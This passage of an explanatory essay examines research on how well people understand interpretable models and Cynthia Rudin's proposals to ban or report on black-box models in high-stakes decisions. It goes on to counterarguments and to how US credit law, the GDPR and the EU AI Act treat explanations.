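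Difficulty also depends on the task. Deciding whether a changed fact would alter the answer took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Added complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. The largest sets had only ten lines, so the experiment does not show how people would do with a hundred.

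A model's layout also affects how well people understand it. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. In another study, on credit scoring, people did better with decision tables than with other forms.

People can also misread a small decision tree. Many participants in Bell and colleagues' study assumed that the variable in a tree's first question was the most important. That question might separate only a few unusual cases, while another variable appears in several later questions and determines most of the predictions.

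Removing variables can also make people doubt a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the two-variable model too simple because they could see six facts that it did not use. *Gamut* found that professional data scientists often balance simplicity against completeness and adapt explanations to their audience. The number of leaves in a decision tree does not show whether it has the right balance for a particular reader.

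### Experts and developers

Most of these participants were not experts, and many had only a few minutes with each model. HIVE's studies took 7 to 14 minutes on average. A neurologist who uses the 2HELPS2B seizure score for years can memorise it, knows what each EEG pattern looks like, and may learn for which patients the score is wrong. None of these experiments tested professionals on an interpretable model they use in their daily work, so the results may understate how well such people can understand and correct one.

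Expertise does not guarantee careful reading, though. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the 2024 experiment found no sign that experience prevented satisficing.

Evidence from clinical settings is also mixed. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, the average time per case rose from 36 to 43 seconds as explanations became more elaborate, but participants spent no longer on cases where the explanation was wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which very detailed explanations from clinical systems increased trust but led people to rely on the systems too much. Both studies tested explanations that accompany a system's advice, so they provide only indirect evidence about models that doctors can read in full.

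Many benefits of interpretability come before anyone uses the model on real cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading apartment because they had seen from their formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier evidence that people are better at debugging a model when they have an accurate idea of how it behaves. If a developer finds and corrects the asthma error in the pneumonia model, patients benefit even if none of their doctors would have noticed the error.

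Developers also miss faults, but only one of them has to notice each fault. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike at age 38. If five similar people checked the model independently, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would notice the spike. Only one of the 11 noticed that three job categories were duplicates of one another, and five people would have about a 38% chance of catching a fault that hard to see.

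## When should an interpretable model be required?

People can check a model for faults only if its owner lets them read it. Rudin argues that companies have a financial reason not to, since a customer who can read a three-rule list need not keep paying for its predictions. She sees no way around this obstacle except policy, and put forward two possible rules:

- A ban: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.
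- A reporting duty: any organisation that introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are.

Under the ban, selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. Rudin expects this to rule out commercial models for predicting reoffending and possibly credit scores, but warns that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. She thinks the weaker reporting duty might have a similar effect to the ban, because organisations would have to try interpretable methods and would risk criticism if they did so carelessly.

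### Who has to prove what?

Rudin would make sellers responsible for ensuring that they use a black box only when no transparent model exists. Taken literally, this rule would require a proof that no seller could give. An exact solver can show that no tree with three levels of questions fits the training data as well as the black box, but this does not rule out additive models or forms that nobody has invented yet. A workable rule would have to require a reasonable search instead. For example, a regulator could name several methods, say how thoroughly to tune them, and allow the black box only if it beats them all.

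Another option is to let outsiders challenge a black box by producing an equally accurate interpretable model. Researchers did roughly this with COMPAS, which was possible only because the Broward County data were public. A company that sells software to hospitals could not simply publish its patient records.

The reporting duty has a similar weakness. The seller trains both models and gains if the interpretable one does badly, so it might compare carefully tuned boosted trees with a CART tree or an untuned EBM. Critics could expose this only if they had the data to repeat the comparison.

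Someone also has to define "equally accurate." Suppose a black box misclassifies 20% of 1,000 test patients, an interpretable model misclassifies 21%, and exactly one of the two is right for 10% of the patients. The 95% confidence interval for the black box's advantage then runs from about −1 to 3 percentage points. That is too wide to establish either that the black box is more accurate or that the interpretable model is within two points of it, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose.

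With 10,000 patients and the same error rates, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. That is enough to show that the black box is more accurate, but by less than two points. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a gap to accept, as drug regulators do when a company wants to show that a new treatment is no worse than an existing one.

The choice of test cases can also hide a difference in accuracy. If four-fifths of the cases are easy enough that both models get them right, a five-point accuracy gap on the difficult ones shrinks to one point overall. The regulator would also need to limit the model's size or form for each use, since a seller could otherwise call a decision tree with 1,024 leaves interpretable.

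### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some critics deny that people need to understand a model at all. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and that nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely on trials showing that these drugs work. London argued that they could likewise rely on a diagnostic model whose accuracy has been carefully validated.

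Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, although they share Rudin's view that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for individual decisions. They recommended rigorous validation, including on data from other hospitals, instead of interpretable models.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the scanners, the patients and how staff keep records. A network that has learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images may do well at one hospital and badly at the next. A trial that let the pneumonia model decide who went home could have exposed its error about asthma, but only by putting patients in danger.

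Interpretable models need validation too. Reading the 2HELPS2B seizure score would not have revealed that it underestimates the risk of patients who score 2. One of Rudin's examples also supports London's view. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary BreezoMeter model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin objects that outsiders will never learn what went wrong. But she also writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's index would have given a reliable result, and she describes that index as vigorously tested.

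Even when a prediction is accurate, people may not know how to combine it with facts the model lacks. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account separately, and many may not know this. The seller could state this in the instructions. With a readable model, judges could also check for omissions the seller had not thought to mention, though they would still have to decide how much weight to give the missing facts.

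#### The opaque surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Rudin and colleagues respond to this kind of example by saying that the choice will be moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. They see no reason to expect it to perform worse, since interpretable models can handle even the hardest image benchmarks. But this is a forecast about a machine nobody has built, so it does not help a patient who needs an operation now. Rudin's ban would still let that patient choose the black-box AI, because it applies only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

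An interpretable surgeon with an 88% cure rate would be a harder case. Choosing it over the black box would leave 20 more of every 1,000 patients uncured. The ban would allow the black box if a two-point gap counts as a real difference, and the reporting duty would only make the gap public.

Hinton's patient also has advantages over a loan applicant, because the patient chooses the surgeon and later learns whether the operation worked. The applicant does not choose the bank's model and, if wrongly rejected, never gets the chance to repay that loan. The bank may therefore never discover the mistake from its own records, so being able to find it by reading the model matters more.

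#### Human decisions are opaque too

Lipton observed that judges and doctors cannot show how their brains reach a decision, so critics can call it a double standard to demand more from a machine. This is a good argument against replacing an accurate black box with an unaided and less accurate person, but neither of Rudin's rules requires that. The ban applies only when someone can build a readable model, an option that doesn't exist for human judges. An error in a model can also spread further, because every court that uses the model will repeat the error, while one judge's bad habit affects only the people who appear before that judge.

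### Secrecy, profit and gaming

Rudin accepts that secrecy encourages investment, and says BreezoMeter might not have developed its technology if it had been forced to make its models transparent. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. This could suit a seizure score that stays the same for years, but is less suitable for a fraud model that needs frequent updates, unless someone also pays for maintenance.

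She also objects that companies can profit from a model without being responsible for individual predictions. A prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistyped entry, while the company that sold the model loses nothing. Making companies pay for such mistakes would be a more direct remedy, but the prisoner would first have to show that the entry changed the score. Glenn Rodríguez could not show this with COMPAS.

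Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a model if they know how it works. Rudin replies that a model that can be gamed was probably badly designed, because improving a score should require improving the thing it measures. For example, someone who pays off debts to raise a credit score also becomes a safer borrower.

That reply works for variables that affect the outcome, but many useful predictors are only correlated with it. If people who apply for loans at 3 a.m. default more often, an applicant who learns this can apply at noon without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, thieves who know that a bank checks transfers above $10,000 will send $9,900. The risk is much smaller for the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, since defendants cannot change their age or past offences. COMPAS also uses defendants' own answers, which they could adjust if they knew the formula.

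An organization can use an interpretable model without making it public. A bank's fraud team could read its rule list and show it to a regulator while keeping it from customers. The list would still be a black box to customers, but people with the power to correct it could check it.

### What the law requires now

US federal credit law and the EU's main laws on data and AI require explanations but not interpretable models. They differ in who receives an explanation and how closely it must match what the model does.

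#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, which in effect requires explanations to be faithful.

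The commentary describes one way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for other applicants and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for existing debt, where the average is 30, and 25 for payment history, where the average is 28. Debt is then the main reason.

This method is easy to use with a scoring system or an additive model. A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to calculate them, and these methods often disagree about which variable matters most. The law does not forbid using a neural network, but a lender that uses one risks stating the wrong reasons.

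#### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in them. In 2018 Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since given a partial answer, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment, and another asked the EU court what the company had to provide.

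The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A surrogate that matched the company's decisions but used different variables would presumably fail this test. The Court also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A bank therefore could not comply by sending a customer 400,000 weights, though a list of three rules might need little more than plain wording.

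The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A lender can find this out for a black box by rerunning it with altered inputs. Rudin doubts that such answers are enough for high-stakes decisions. A program might report $1,000 less debt as the smallest change that would have qualified an applicant. But the applicant might find it easier to earn more, and the program has no information about that.

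Under the GDPR, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled that national law cannot contain a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used for decisions about people. *Article 13*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, such as banks and hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify how much transparency is sufficient. The instructions supplied with a system must describe its ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a black box with a post-hoc explanation could probably comply.

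*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not explain every step of the model's calculation.

The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

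Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the law firm COBALT, the 2027 date applies to credit assessment and the 2028 date to medical devices.

Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left this date unchanged. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and *Article 113* delays until December 2027 the section that classifies them as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

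Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes priority where both could apply. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the newer right may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 could still matter when a bank employee makes the final decision using a model's output, because the GDPR provision covers decisions based solely on automated processing. BEUC wants official guidelines that apply the Court's reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case to Article 86.

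Article 13 already requires sellers to state their system's accuracy and the measures they used to test it. If they also had to give the accuracy of the best interpretable model they had tried, the EU would have something close to Rudin's reporting duty. The buyer would still need a way to check that the seller had made a proper attempt to build an accurate interpretable model.
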